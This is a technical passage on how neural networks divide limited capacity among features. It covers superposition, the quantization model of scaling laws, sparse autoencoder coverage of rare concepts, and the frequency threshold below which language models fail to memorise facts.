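When the kurtosis k is above 3, the denominator of the marginal value grows with the feature's capacity Cᵢ, so returns diminish. When k is below 3, the denominator shrinks and returns increase. At k = 3 the marginal value is constant. Giving a feature half a dimension removes 80 per cent of the loss from dropping it when k = 9, half when k = 3, and a third when k = 2. Half a dimension removes more of the loss at high kurtosis because two features rarely take large values on the same input, so their product adds little loss compared with ignoring either one.

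To find the best division when k > 3, set the marginal value equal to λ and let s = √(λ/2). Then

Cᵢ = [(k − 1)vᵢ/s − 2]/(k − 3),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 cut to 1. The value of s is whatever makes the capacities add up to m. (Scherlis and colleagues reuse the letter λ for s, although the marginal value at the optimum is 2s².) The network drops a feature if vᵢ is below 2s/(k − 1) and gives it a dedicated dimension if vᵢ is above s. Features in between get a fraction.

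### Four features in two dimensions

Suppose k = 9 and four features with importances 4, 2, 1 and 0.2 share two dimensions. If the most important feature gets a dimension to itself and the least important gets no capacity, the other two share the remaining dimension. Their capacities add up to (24/s − 4)/6, which equals 1 when s = 2.4. The shadow price is then 2s² = 2 × 2.4² = 11.52.

| Importance | Marginal value at zero capacity | Marginal value at full capacity | Capacity | Remaining loss |
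|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 128 | 8 | 0.78 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 32 | 2 | 0.22 | 3.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.32 |

The marginal value of capacity for the most important feature is above 11.52 even at full capacity, and for the least important feature it is below 11.52 even at zero capacity, so the assumption was right. The feature with importance 1 gets less than a quarter of a dimension, but this removes over half of the loss that dropping the feature would cause.

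The total loss is 6.19. It would be 8.32 if the feature with importance 2 had the second dimension to itself, and also if that dimension were split evenly, so sharing helps here only if the more important feature gets the larger part.

Even with a third dimension, the network wouldn't represent the feature with importance 0.2. When k = 9, features can share a dimension only if their importances are within a factor of 4 of each other. The feature closest in importance to this one is five times as important, so that feature would take up the whole new dimension.

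When k is at most 3, the features with importances 4 and 2 each get a dimension and the other two get none. For example, at k = 2, dropping the feature with importance 1 adds 1 to the loss, while splitting the second dimension evenly adds 3.33.

### Features of different frequency

Scherlis and colleagues give every feature the same distribution, so their formula doesn't directly tell us what happens to a feature that is rarer than the others. But the calculation still works if each feature has its own kurtosis kᵢ. Suppose feature i is present with probability pᵢ, takes values between −1 and 1 when present, and has coefficient uᵢ in the target. Rescaling it to variance 1 gives vᵢ = uᵢpᵢ/3, and its marginal value at zero capacity becomes

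uᵢ²(0.6 − pᵢ/3)²/2.

This marginal value rises only slightly as the feature becomes rarer, so for a given shadow price, rarity alone never causes this network to drop a feature. At full capacity, however, the marginal value is 2vᵢ², which falls with the square of the frequency, so rare features seldom get a dedicated dimension.

For instance, let uᵢ = 1 and s = 0.1. A feature present on 10 per cent of inputs gets 0.24 of a dimension, which removes 73 per cent of the loss from dropping it. A feature present on 1 per cent of inputs gets only 0.022 of a dimension, but this still removes 67 per cent of the loss from dropping that feature.

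The explanation is the same as for the antipodal pair in the autoencoder, where interference also requires both features to be present. However, the networks dropped rarer features in the pentagon and in the larger autoencoders of Guo and colleagues. Whether a network drops a feature for being rare therefore depends on what kind of interference its architecture allows.

### Predicted and trained phase diagrams

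Scherlis and colleagues checked their formula against trained networks with six features and three neurons. Five features had importance 1, and they varied the importance V of the sixth. For k above 3, the formula predicts that the network drops the sixth feature when V is below 10/(3k + 1) and gives it a dedicated dimension when V is above 5(k − 1)/(2k + 4). The table shows these boundaries for features whose values are evenly spread when present.

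| Frequency p | Kurtosis k | Dropped below V = | Dedicated above V = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0.36 | 1.82 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

As all the features become rarer, they share dimensions over a wider range of importance, mostly because the network stops dropping the less important ones. The trained networks behaved much as predicted. When features were dense, the sixth feature jumped from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance passed that of the others, but when features were sparse, its capacity rose gradually from zero to one. The general pattern stayed the same when the researchers replaced the squares with ReLU or GELU, a smoother activation function.

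The autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues fits the formula less well. In its phase diagram, the capacity of the varied feature stays close to 1/2 over a large region, which presumably corresponds to antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could share a dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This didn't happen in the quadratic model or in the autoencoder with five dimensions.

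Scherlis and colleagues attribute the difference to how the directions are grouped. They prove that when capacities add up to the full width, the directions fall into mutually perpendicular groups, and the capacities in each group add up to a whole number. The quadratic model puts all its shared features into one large group, which can divide its dimensions in any proportion. The autoencoder tends to form many small groups, such as pairs, which restricts the possible divisions but lets each group have its own scale of lengths. Its capacities can therefore stay at simple fractions where a smooth version of the marginal value rule predicts gradual change.

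### What capacity doesn't measure

Capacity is a property of the feature directions, and arrangements with equal capacities can have very different losses. Two features have a capacity of 1/2 each whether they point in opposite directions or in the same direction. For rare features in the autoencoder, the opposite pair removes most of the loss, while the aligned pair is hardly better than dropping one feature. Shi and colleagues note more generally that Cᵢ doesn't specify a decoder, how accurately it recovers the feature, or whether the rest of the network uses the result.

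It is especially hard to establish that a network uses a feature. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that suitable random networks contain a readable signal for whether any two sparse features are both present, even though these networks have not been trained to use it. Showing that a network relies on a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output. In one experiment they describe, switching off a neuron that detected French text raised the loss by 8 per cent in a language model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion.

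The formula also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. It assumes independent features in a single layer. When features are correlated, part of the overlap that lowers Cᵢ may be useful, as it was for "December" and "Christmas". In a deep network, a feature may be spread over several layers, so its capacity in any one layer could be misleading.

Sparsity doesn't guarantee that features will share neurons either. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 hidden neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. When trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. When the experimenters raised errors to a power between 2.5 and 8 instead, the network spread its error almost evenly across the features. With the fourth power, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons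 and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. A higher power penalizes large errors more, so dropping a feature completely probably adds too much to the loss. The returns to capacity therefore depend on the task and the loss function as well as on the features.

### Counting features in trained networks

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so researchers can't calculate Cᵢ for them directly. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate a total instead. They start with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For each direction, they calculate its share qᵢ of all the activation in the dictionary over many inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

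exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

Four directions with equal shares count as four features. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the four count as about 2.6 features.

Bereska and colleagues tested this on 100 toy networks with 20 features and 5 neurons. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' own weights. They then applied it to Pythia-70M, a small language model. In one layer, 21,000 dictionary directions were active at some point, but the effective number was much lower. (The text of the paper gives 5,600 and a figure caption gives 10,000.)

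This measure has a serious drawback for studying neglect. A rarely active feature has a small share, so it adds little to the count even if the network represents it perfectly. We therefore can't tell from a low count whether a network has dropped its rare features. The count also depends on the sparse autoencoder. When the sparsity penalty was too weak, the count kept rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing counts only between networks measured in the same way.

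Such comparisons give some indirect evidence of a limited budget. *Dropout*, which switches off neurons at random during training, reduced the effective number of features by up to half, with the largest effect in narrow networks. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature has to occupy several neurons to survive dropout, which leaves room for fewer features. They also compressed small transformers that reverse or sort sequences. Once the number of neurons had fallen to the effective number of features, further compression damaged performance and didn't lead features to share neurons more. They attribute this to the features being active too often, which would fit the all-or-nothing allocation that the quadratic model predicts for dense features.

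The main experiments concern adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to make it fail. This increased the number of effective features on two-class tasks, in some cases doubling it, but reduced the number by up to 60 per cent on ten-class tasks. The effect also depended on width. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained features even with ten classes. A fixed budget could explain this pattern, since a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist the altered inputs, while one without it has to drop some features. But the counts don't identify which features disappeared, so they can't confirm that those features had the lowest marginal value.

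## How the frequency distribution shapes what wider networks keep

By the marginal value rule, a larger network should use its extra capacity for whatever reduces the loss most. In the simplest version of this idea, networks learn the most frequent items and drop the rest. If this is right, how fast the loss falls as networks grow depends on the frequency distribution, and researchers can measure that rate even when they can't list the features.

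### Learning the most frequent items first

The average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models get larger, roughly as a power law, although particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to explain both observations in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. A piece might be a fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. In this model, learning each piece produces a sudden gain, and the average over many such gains looks smooth.

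Let p_k be the probability that a random example calls for the kth most frequent item, and suppose that

p_k = k^(−α)/ζ(α),

where α is greater than 1 and ζ(α) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose also that each example calls for one item, and that the loss on the example is b if the network hasn't learned the item and a if it has. A network that has learned the n most frequent items then has an expected loss of

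L(n) = a + (b − a) Σₖ>ₙ p_k.

The loss above the minimum a is therefore proportional to the summed frequency of the dropped items. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L(n) − a ≈ (b − a) n^(−(α−1)) / ((α − 1)ζ(α)),

which is also a power law, with an exponent one lower than that of the frequencies. For example, if α = 2, the items below rank 10 account for about 5.8 per cent of examples and those below rank 20 for about 3.0 per cent, so doubling n roughly halves the excess loss. (Michaud and colleagues write the frequency exponent as α + 1, so their α is one less than the α in these formulas.)

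If every item takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls with size at the same exponent, α − 1. If a network needs τ examples of an item to learn it, it can learn roughly (D/τ)^(1/α) items from a dataset of D examples, even if it has room for more. The excess loss then falls as D^(−(α−1)/α). With α = 1.5, the exponent is 1/2 for parameters and 1/3 for data.

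The derivation gives every item the same importance, b − a. This is unrealistic because a network that predicts words from their overall frequencies has a higher loss on rare words than on common ones. Michaud and colleagues repeat the calculation with a starting loss of −log p_k and again get a power law, multiplied by a slowly changing logarithmic factor. An item with p = 0.0001 is then twice as important as one with p = 0.01 but a hundred times rarer, so the network should still learn the more common item first.

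### Tests on an artificial task and on language models

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 1.4. Each input specifies one subtask and supplies 100 bits, and the network has to tell whether the number of ones in three positions specific to that subtask is odd or even. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. They had to reach a rough minimum size to learn each subtask, and this minimum was generally lower for more common subtasks. The average loss fell approximately as a power law with network size.

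When the researchers varied the frequency distribution, the loss fell with network size more slowly than the theory predicted for small α and faster for large α. They suggest that a network's size may affect both how much it can hold and how well it trains. Narrow networks might therefore have had room for some of the subtasks they didn't learn.

For real language, nobody has a list of the items or their frequencies. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia language models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the tables that convert words to vectors and back). They left out the largest model, which was off the trend. For the six smallest, the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters with an exponent of 0.083. According to the quantization model, this exponent implies that α is about 1.083. The tail is then so long that halving the excess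 loss would require learning about 4,200 times as many items.

To estimate α separately, they took 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the smallest model predicted correctly and confidently. They calculated how training on each token would change the weights (its gradient), then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the network uses the same mechanism to predict them. One group contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. Group size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with an expected 1.08.

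Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty of this estimate at 0.2 or more. The same method gave about 1.1 on the artificial task, where the true exponent was 1.4. Errors of this size matter a lot because the loss depends on α − 1, so raising α from 1.08 to 1.24 triples the exponent with which the loss falls. The groups also contain only tokens that the smallest model already predicted well, so they can't show which items it had dropped.

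There is also some evidence against the idea that items are indivisible. For most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than just one. This could mean that predicting most tokens requires several items, each appearing at a different size. But Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that gradual learning may be a simpler explanation.

### Learning many items in parallel

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) develops a gradual version of the model. Brill represents possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points at random. A link means that the same rule gives the right answer for both points. Linked points form clusters, and at a critical density of links, cluster sizes follow a power law, with exponent α = 2 for data with many dimensions. Each cluster corresponds to one item, whose frequency is proportional to the cluster's size.

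The difference from the quantization model is that a network can learn a cluster's rule more or less accurately. If the network spends n_k units of capacity on cluster k, the remaining loss is proportional to

k^(−α) · n_k^(−β),

where β is larger for rules that are easier to approximate. The marginal value of cluster k is proportional to k^(−α) · n_k^(−β−1). By the marginal value rule, n_k is then proportional to k^(−α/(β+1)) up to some cutoff rank, and clusters beyond the cutoff get nothing.

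For example, suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and the cutoff is at rank 100. Cluster k then gets about 100/k units. The largest cluster gets 100 units, which remove 99 per cent of its loss. The tenth gets 10, which remove 90 per cent, and the fiftieth gets 2, which remove half. The network has barely started to learn the hundredth. It spreads about 500 units across the 100 clusters in total, whereas under the quantization model it would use them to learn 500 items completely.

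A larger network therefore handles common items better while it starts to learn rarer ones. Brill writes that networks learn quanta "gradually in parallel". This would explain why the loss on most tokens falls at several network sizes, even for tokens that depend on a single item.

Brill tested the calculation on simulated clusters. He used a form of nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts a value from the closest training example, instead of a neural network. He tried 2,000 random combinations of the cutoff and the steepness of the allocation, and the best were close to the prediction. This supports the calculation of the best division but is not evidence that training a neural network finds it.

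### Changing what a network drops without changing the data

In both models, items below some frequency get no capacity. Experiments with the small autoencoder suggest that this depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data and the width.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues on equally important features with frequencies proportional to rank^(−α). Their α is the frequency exponent itself, so their α = 1.5 describes the same data as α = 0.5 in the quantization model paper. Most of their networks had 10 to 100 dimensions for 1,000 features, and an average of one feature was active per input.

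Liu and colleagues also varied *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Positive decay shortens the features' directions, while for negative values they used a rule that pulls the length of each direction towards 1. With enough positive decay, a network represented about as many features as it had dimensions, mainly the most frequent ones, and the directions of the others shrank to almost nothing. With negative decay, nearly all the features had a direction of length close to 1. They call the first outcome *weak superposition* and the second *strong superposition*.

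The data and the width were the same in both cases, so weight decay decided whether the network dropped rare features. It probably affects rare features most because it acts at every step, while training strengthens a rare feature's direction only on examples that contain the feature.

Networks with strong superposition also had a lower loss than networks of the same width with weak superposition. Limited width therefore didn't force networks to drop those features, since networks of the same width could keep them and perform better. Very strong weight decay even left networks representing fewer features than they had dimensions. If a rare feature is missing from a network trained with weight decay, its absence may not be evidence of a shortage of capacity.

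### How fast the loss falls in each case

In weak superposition, nearly all of the loss comes from the dropped features. The features in these experiments take values between 0 and 2 when active, so the loss is about 4/3 times the summed frequency of the dropped features. If the network keeps the m most frequent features, one for each dimension, and α is greater than 1, the loss falls as

m^(−(α−1)).

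This is the quantization model's result, with width in place of the number of items. The measured exponents were close to this prediction in the networks nearest to the ideal case. When the frequencies fell exponentially or linearly with rank, the loss of networks with weak superposition did not follow a power law.

If α is exactly 1, which is roughly its value for words, the loss falls more slowly than any power law. For the 100,000 words in the earlier example, widening the network from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions reduces the dropped share of occurrences only from 38 to about 32 per cent.

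In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference, which is proportional to the squared overlap between feature directions. In a network of width m, the squared overlaps of a unit vector with m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so its average squared overlap with a random direction is 1/m. When there are many more features than dimensions, even the best arrangement is hardly better than a random one. Doubling the width therefore halves the interference for a wide range of frequency distributions.

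However, only about m²/2 directions can keep all their overlaps this small. Liu and colleagues found that the rarer features beyond this number crowd together with larger overlaps. In the worst case, the errors on these features don't shrink at all as the network widens. Their contribution is then proportional to the summed frequency beyond rank m²/2, which falls as m^(−2(α−1)). Across the trained networks, the loss fell with an exponent of approximately

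max{1, 2(α − 1)}.

The larger exponent applies, which is somewhat surprising. When a loss has two parts, the part that falls more slowly normally dominates in wide networks, and that would give the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training adapts the arrangement to the data. For instance, when frequencies fall steeply, the common features get smaller overlaps than average. The researchers observed the rule but could not derive it. In networks so wide that m²/2 exceeded the number of features, the exponent stayed below 2(α − 1) for steep distributions.

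The table shows how much of the loss disappears when the width doubles.

| Frequency exponent α | Loss exponent, weak superposition | Reduction in loss | Loss exponent, strong superposition | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 13% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 1 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 43% | 1.6 | 67% |

At α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by 29 per cent if the network drops rare features and by 50 per cent if it keeps every feature with some overlap. The difference is greatest when the tail is long. At α = 1.2, a network that drops rare features must be 32 times as wide to halve its loss, because each new dimension adds only one rare feature.

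### Frequency and the quality of a representation

In strong superposition, frequency affects how well a network represents a feature more than whether it represents the feature at all. As in the networks of Guo and colleagues, more frequent features received less interference and had slightly longer directions. A network with 20 dimensions for 1,000 features would keep about 20 of them in weak superposition and drop the other 980. In strong superposition, it would give all 1,000 a direction, and about 200 of them would have small overlaps.

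These results do not establish that such a network keeps everything, because Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than 1/2, without testing how well the network recovered the feature's value. In some networks, the mean squared overlap among the rarer features was close to 1, meaning they pointed in almost the same or opposite directions. A network with several rare features along nearly the same direction could represent that one of them was present but not which one, as with the merged pairs Elhage and colleagues found. If we count a feature only when a decoder can recover part of its variance, as Shi and colleagues do, some of these features might be closer to dropped than to shared.

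### Evidence from the output layer of language models

Liu and colleagues looked for strong superposition in four families of language models (GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of weights in the output layer as that feature's direction, so tens of thousands of features share at most a few thousand dimensions. No row had zero length, and the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions.

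They also fitted the models' loss with a power law in width plus a constant for each combination of model family and test text, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, another family of language models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results. The token frequencies had an α close to 1, where weak superposition predicts that loss falls only logarithmically with width, so the measured exponents fit strong superposition much better.

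This seems to conflict with the exponent of 0.083 for the Pythia models. The number of parameters grows roughly as m^2.5, so 0.083 for parameters corresponds to only about 0.21 for width. Much of the difference probably comes from how the loss was fitted. Liu and colleagues include a constant for the part of the loss that no increase in width can remove, because language is partly unpredictable, while Michaud and colleagues appear to fit a power law to the whole loss. A fit to Chinchilla that includes a constant gives an exponent of 0.35 for parameters. Under the quantization model, that implies α = 1.35, whereas the Pythia exponent implies 1.08. The estimate of 1.24 from the token groups is too uncertain to distinguish between these two values.

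The overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. The result mainly shows that the rows are well spread out. The non-zero rows also do not show that a network has kept its rare concepts. The output layer has to give every token a probability, and a row of zeros would give a rare token a middling score when it should usually have a very low one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training objective favours non-zero rows with negative overlaps for unimportant tokens. A rare token's row could therefore serve mostly to make that token unlikely.

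A token is also much simpler than most things a network might neglect. A network can have a row for "ream" without representing how many sheets are in one. Shi and colleagues conclude that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but don't identify why the loss falls in the network as a whole. They propose testing this more directly by changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether interference predicts the change in loss. The other layers matter too, because larger models are usually deeper as well as wider. Liu and colleagues expect the loss from limited depth to fall at a similar rate, but they didn't measure it.

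### Evidence from individual neurons

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared neurons in independently trained language models with up to 30 billion parameters. They ran pairs of models on the same text and matched two neurons if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matched neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, so models with four times as many neurons had only about 2 to 2.6 times as many matches.

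In larger models, the matched neurons became more selective, while the others remained unselective. The matched neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more to code and mathematics and less to general prose. Greater exposure to code and mathematics can't explain this shift because all the Pythia models had the same training data.

Dravid and colleagues explain these results with another allocation problem. Let w_r be the importance of the feature at rank r, which in their model includes its frequency, and let s_r measure how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network maximises

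Σᵣ w_r log(1 + s_r),

with a limit on the sum of the s_r that is proportional to the number of neurons. If importance falls as r^(−q), the solution is

s_r = (r₀/r)^q − 1

for features above the cutoff rank r₀, and zero for the rest. With q = 2, a feature at a tenth of the cutoff rank has an isolation score of 99, and one at half the cutoff rank has a score of 3. As the network grows, the cutoff moves to rarer features, and the features already above it become cleaner. The cutoff rank grows as the number of neurons to the power 1/q, so the measured exponents correspond to values of q between about 1.4 and 2.

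In this model, the network can still represent a feature beyond the cutoff through a mixture of neurons, although the feature has no neuron mostly to itself. Importance again affects how well the network represents a feature. The support for this is indirect, because Dravid and colleagues did not measure the frequency or importance of individual features, and matched neurons are only part of what models have in common.

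### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

With sparse autoencoders, researchers can study frequency in natural data more directly, because they choose the size of the dictionary and can estimate how often a concept occurs in text. The limited resource is the number of directions, or units, in the dictionary.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an early large experiment, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be to include a unit for it. A larger dictionary had units for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. But even in a dictionary of 34 million units, they found units for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs.

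Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs, including those for which the sparse autoencoder had no unit, so a missing unit doesn't imply that the language model lacks the concept. The experiment does show that frequency matters for the autoencoder, which is a network with a limited budget trained on natural data.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) give a simple explanation in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. Suppose a feature is either on or off. Without a unit for the feature, the autoencoder has a loss of 1 whenever the feature is present. With one unit, it reconstructs the feature perfectly and incurs only a small penalty c for using the unit. A unit for a feature with frequency p therefore reduces the average loss by p(1 − c), so the best dictionary of N units covers the N most frequent features. This is the quantization model with units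 in place of learned items, and the excess loss falls as N^(−(α−1)).

But some features vary continuously, and one unit may not be enough to represent them. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained sparse autoencoders on points around a circle, the loss kept falling slightly as they added up to several dozen units, because each unit could cover a smaller part of the circle. A common continuous feature can therefore take up many units that would otherwise go to rare features.

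In an analysis based on Brill's allocation model, if the loss on each feature falls as its number of units to the power −β, and β is less than α − 1, the number of features with at least one unit grows only as N^((1+β)/α), where N is the total number of units. With α = 1.5 and β = 0.2, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about 6.3 times as many features. A single feature can be enough to limit coverage. In one simulation with α = 1.5, only the most common feature varied continuously, and a dictionary of 100 million units covered just 3 million features.

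It is unclear whether this happens in real sparse autoencoders, because nobody knows the true frequencies of the features or the shapes along which they vary. The shape makes a large difference. When the artificial points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in their angle, the loss soon stopped falling as the dictionary grew. If features in language models vary in strength in the same way, common features would take up fewer units and leave more for rare ones.

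## The threshold frequency below which language models do not learn a fact

The number of units limits what a sparse autoencoder can cover. For a language model learning facts, the limit is the number of bits its weights can hold. Facts are convenient for studying what a model fails to learn because researchers can invent them and control how often each one appears in training.

### How researchers count stored bits

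The estimates of storage capacity range from about 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. All of them compare how unpredictable the data are with how well the trained model predicts them. Suppose a person attended one of 300 universities, each equally likely. A model with no information about this person gives the right university a probability of 1/300, a loss of log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If training raises that probability to 1/4, the loss falls to 2 bits, so the other 6.2 bits must have come from the weights.

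Allen-Zhu and Li add up these savings over every person and attribute, do the same for the names, and divide the total by the number of parameters. They use only the loss on the words that state a fact, because a phrase like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" isn't specific to any person. The facts also have to be random, because if they were fixed in advance, a designer could build them into the architecture and the model could output them without any trained weights.

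With 1,000 exposures per fact, none of their models stored more than 2.3 bits per parameter, and models that needed to store 1.8 bits per parameter or less learned nearly everything. The boundary between datasets that fit and datasets that don't is therefore fairly sharp. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely changed the capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

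Morris and colleagues used random sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so one sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They counted the total bits in the dataset and subtracted the bits needed to encode it using the trained model's predictions. As the datasets grew, the difference levelled off, reaching about 25 million bits for a model with 6.9 million parameters, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

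Basareh and colleagues applied a stricter test that required perfect recall, so a network that had narrowed an answer to two candidates got no credit. That may be part of why their figure of 2.04 to 2.19 is lower than that of Morris and colleagues. Allen-Zhu and Li gave credit for partial knowledge, but their models also had to learn the English sentences around the facts.

The networks of Basareh and colleagues learned even the rarest facts in datasets that followed Zipf's law, so rarity alone doesn't stop a network with enough capacity and training from learning a fact. Without enough capacity, extra training doesn't seem to help much. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024), models with 44 and 69 million parameters had to memorise entries from a table of company information. Once the table exceeded a certain size, they never memorised more than 95 per cent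 of the entries, even after 3,000 passes.

### Biographies mixed with web text

In all of these experiments, the models had little to learn besides the facts or sequences that the researchers were counting. Real language models learn facts from mixed text, most of which is about something else. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed ordinary web text with invented biographies that gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They then trained Pythia-architecture models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and tested how many of the biographical details each could recall.

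The main variable was the share of the training text that consisted of biographies. A model with 70 million parameters, trained with 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing at any share up to 25 per cent, and its accuracy improved only above 30 per cent. A model with 410 million parameters had near-zero accuracy at 30 per cent, but at 40 per cent it got 80 per cent of the details right. Enlarging the model at a fixed share produced a similar jump in accuracy.

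The 70-million-parameter model had enough room for the biographies, which contain about 15 million bits in total, or about 47 bits each. A model of that size can store about 140 million bits if it has nothing else to learn. Yet when biographies made up 20 per cent of the training data, the model's accuracy stayed close to zero even after Gu and colleagues had shown it each biography about 3,000 times, three times as often as Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach full capacity.

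### An ideal learner with a limited memory

Gu and colleagues explain these results with an idealised learner. It can retain at most M bits of information about its training data, and within that limit it achieves the lowest possible average loss on new text from the same mixture. It has no training procedure, so poor optimisation or too little training can't explain what it fails to learn.

Their Theorem 4.2 covers a dataset made up only of facts. Suppose there are K facts, each called for with probability p and each containing H unpredictable bits. The lowest loss the learner can reach is

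L(M) = L(0) − p · min(M, KH).

Each stored bit removes one bit of loss whenever its fact comes up, so it lowers the expected loss by p, the probability of that fact. This reduction is the same however many bits the learner has already stored, so the loss falls linearly with the number of stored bits until every fact is stored. The theorem is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that stored knowledge grows in proportion to model size.

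The size of a fact doesn't affect its priority. A birth date takes about twice as many bits to store as a university, but not learning it also adds about twice as much loss each time it appears. Choosing which facts to store is a knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. A fact's weight is the number of bits it takes up, and its value is the loss that storing it removes. That loss is proportional to the fact's bits times its frequency, so its value per bit depends only on its frequency.

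Theorem 4.3 adds the web text. Let r be the share of biographies in the mixture, p the frequency of each fact within the biographies, and m the number of bits the learner spends on them. If W(M) is the lowest loss on web text with M bits of memory, the total loss is

r(L(0) − pm) + (1 − r)W(M − m).

Web text has diminishing returns. The first bits go to very common patterns and later ones to rarer and rarer things, so the curve W flattens as M grows. Writing |W′| for its steepness, a bit spent on web text is worth (1 − r)|W′|, while a bit spent on biographies is always worth rp. There are then two clear cases:

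- If rp is less than (1 − r)|W′(M)|, even the first bit is worth more when spent on web text, and the learner stores none of the biographies.
- If rp is greater than (1 − r)|W′(M − KH)|, even the last bit is worth more when spent on biographies, and the learner stores all of them.

In between, it stores some of them. This range is narrow if the biographies would take up only a small part of the memory, because W is almost as steep at M − KH as at M. A small increase in r can then take the learner from storing none of the biographies to storing all of them.

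The marginal value rule applies here too, and the marginal value of using capacity for web text sets the threshold for storing biographies. Because the marginal value of storing biographies is constant, giving them a little capacity brings no gain, whereas it did for sparse features in the quadratic model of Scherlis and colleagues. Their model behaved just as abruptly when the kurtosis was exactly 3 and the marginal value didn't depend on capacity.

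The rules a model learns from web text and can apply to new cases also take up storage. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the information a model retains into reusable rules, facts that the rules don't determine, and a record of which examples were in the training data. If the total is limited, bits used for rules are not available for facts, even when the model uses none on the record. In the paper's experiments on artificial relations, rules and facts competed less in larger models.

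### How the threshold depends on model size

To find the threshold frequency, we need to know how quickly web text loses value as memory grows. Suppose its loss follows the usual power law,

W(M) = W∞ + A · M^(−α),

where W∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of memory can remove. The steepness of this curve is αA · M^(−(α+1)). A fact's frequency in the whole mixture is f = rp, and the learner begins to store it when f reaches

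(1 − r)αA · M^(−(α+1)).

When facts are a small share of the text, 1 − r is close to 1, so the threshold frequency is proportional to M^(−(α+1)).

Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283, which corresponds to α = 0.283. With that exponent, a model ten times as large would have a threshold about 19 times lower. With ten times the memory, the part of the web loss that can still be removed is 1.9 times smaller, and each extra bit is a ten times smaller fraction of the memory. An extra bit therefore reduces the web loss by about 19 times less, so facts that are 19 times rarer become worth storing.

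They also measured the threshold by varying how often biographies appeared and finding the lowest frequency at which models of each size still learned them. The threshold fell as a power of model size, with a measured exponent of 1.152, which implies that a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower.

| Increase in model size | Reduction in threshold, predicted | Reduction in threshold, measured |
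|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 14 times |
| 100 times | 370 times | 200 times |

The agreement is good but a little less impressive than it looks. Taking the slope of any power law produces the 1 in α + 1, so we learn mainly about α from the measurement, and 0.152 is only about half of 0.283. This difference would matter when extrapolating to much larger models, as the last row of the table suggests.

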